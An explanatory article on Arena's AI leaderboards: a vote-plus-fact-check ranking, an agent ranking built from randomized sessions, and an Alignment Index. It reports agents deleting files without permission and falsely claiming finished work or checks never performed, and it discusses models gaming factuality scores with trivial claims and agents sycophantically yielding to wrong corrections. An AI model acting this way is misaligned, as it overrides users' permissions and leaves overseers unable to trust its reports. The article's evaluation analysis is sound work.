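In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks. Its software picks battles at random, breaks the answers into separate claims and keeps those that somebody could verify on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then chooses the scores that best fit both kinds of result, by minimizing

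total error = (1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on fact-checks

The weight w is 25% by default, but the ordinary ranking remains the standard one, and visitors have to switch to the new version.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true. A model's score from votes had only a weak positive correlation with its score from fact-checks, so the vote ranking is a poor guide to which model makes the fewest false claims. As the weight on fact-checks increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

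At Arena's default weight, a less factual model can still rank first if it is popular enough, although Arena says that models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". When models are close, the combined score is roughly a weighted average of the vote and factuality scores. A model that leads by 60 points on votes and trails by 100 on facts would still come out about 20 points ahead (0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 100).

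A model can also improve its factual average without correcting anything. An answer with one true claim and one false one averages about 50%, and adding eight true but trivial claims raises it to about 90%. In the factual comparison, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Arena relies on voters to reject empty answers, but they may not reject one that silently goes along with their own mistake. The check also excludes moral judgments, where Arena's voters showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid claims.

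If a model must pass a test before launch, a lead in user votes can't make up for its errors. OpenAI promised to use sycophancy tests this way after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The drawback is that a company must sometimes delay a model that users like, and somebody has to decide how much sycophancy is too much.

Such a test covers only the failures its designers thought of. A company that also trains on its test score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, needs other tests that it keeps out of training. OLMo 3's growing agreement with users' opinions suggests that rewarding checkable answers won't necessarily make a model more independent on other subjects.

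### Ranking agents by their work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line, and often produces something that people can inspect. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents based on such work. The site randomly assigns a model to each session and hides the model's name. The user works with that one agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and has no second answer to compare with its work.

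Arena assigns models to tasks at random instead of comparing them in battles. Since no model systematically gets the easy tasks or the cheerful users, a difference in average results should come from the model. If users approve 66% of the tasks done by one model and 60% of those done by an average model, the first model's effect is +6 points. Arena calculates this effect for each of several signals and averages the effects with equal weights. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had used 1,793,983 sessions to rank 49 models, with Claude Opus 5 first.

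The ranking began with five signals. Arena listed four in November 2026, having dropped a penalty for trying to use tools that don't exist.

| Signal | What counts in the model's favor | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | The user's final click on the task is an approval | The user |
| Praise vs Complaint | The user writes more praise than complaints | The user |
| Steerability | The next response after a correction satisfies the user | The user |
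| Bash Reliability | The agent needs few retries after its own faulty command | The computer |

Three-quarters of the score therefore still comes from user reactions. These are probably better informed than reactions to a chat answer, because a user can run the program or open the spreadsheet before approving it. But users can still miss a serious error in a program that runs or a wrong number in a spreadsheet that looks fine.

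Steerability could reward sycophancy. If a user wrongly tells an agent that it has misread a file, an agent that gives in may satisfy the user and score a success, while one that politely holds its ground may score a failure. Arena has noticed that agents that push back usually sound firm but rarely hold their position, a habit it calls "Bluster". Checking first whether the user's correction was right would make this signal fairer.

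The ranking of models depends on which signals are counted. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first overall, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On Task Completion alone, it was 4 points ahead of Opus and 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nearly all of its overall lead must come from the other signals, so a customer who mainly wants finished tasks might reasonably pick one of the cheaper models.

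In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which measures some failures that users may not notice. It covers agents that act without permission, attribute to the user something that the evidence contradicts, or claim to have finished when they haven't. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, though even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never performed. A false claim of completion can lead the user to approve the work, so the index is a useful check on the Task Completion score.

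Developers can also use such checks as a reward. In November 2026 Arena reported an experiment in which AI agents judged applications by operating them as a user would. Training a model on a reward based only on these interactions, without human votes, raised its Arena score by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of battles against an otherwise equal model. Software is an unusually favorable case, because a broken button fails for everyone who presses it, whereas a similar test can't detect bad advice about a marriage.
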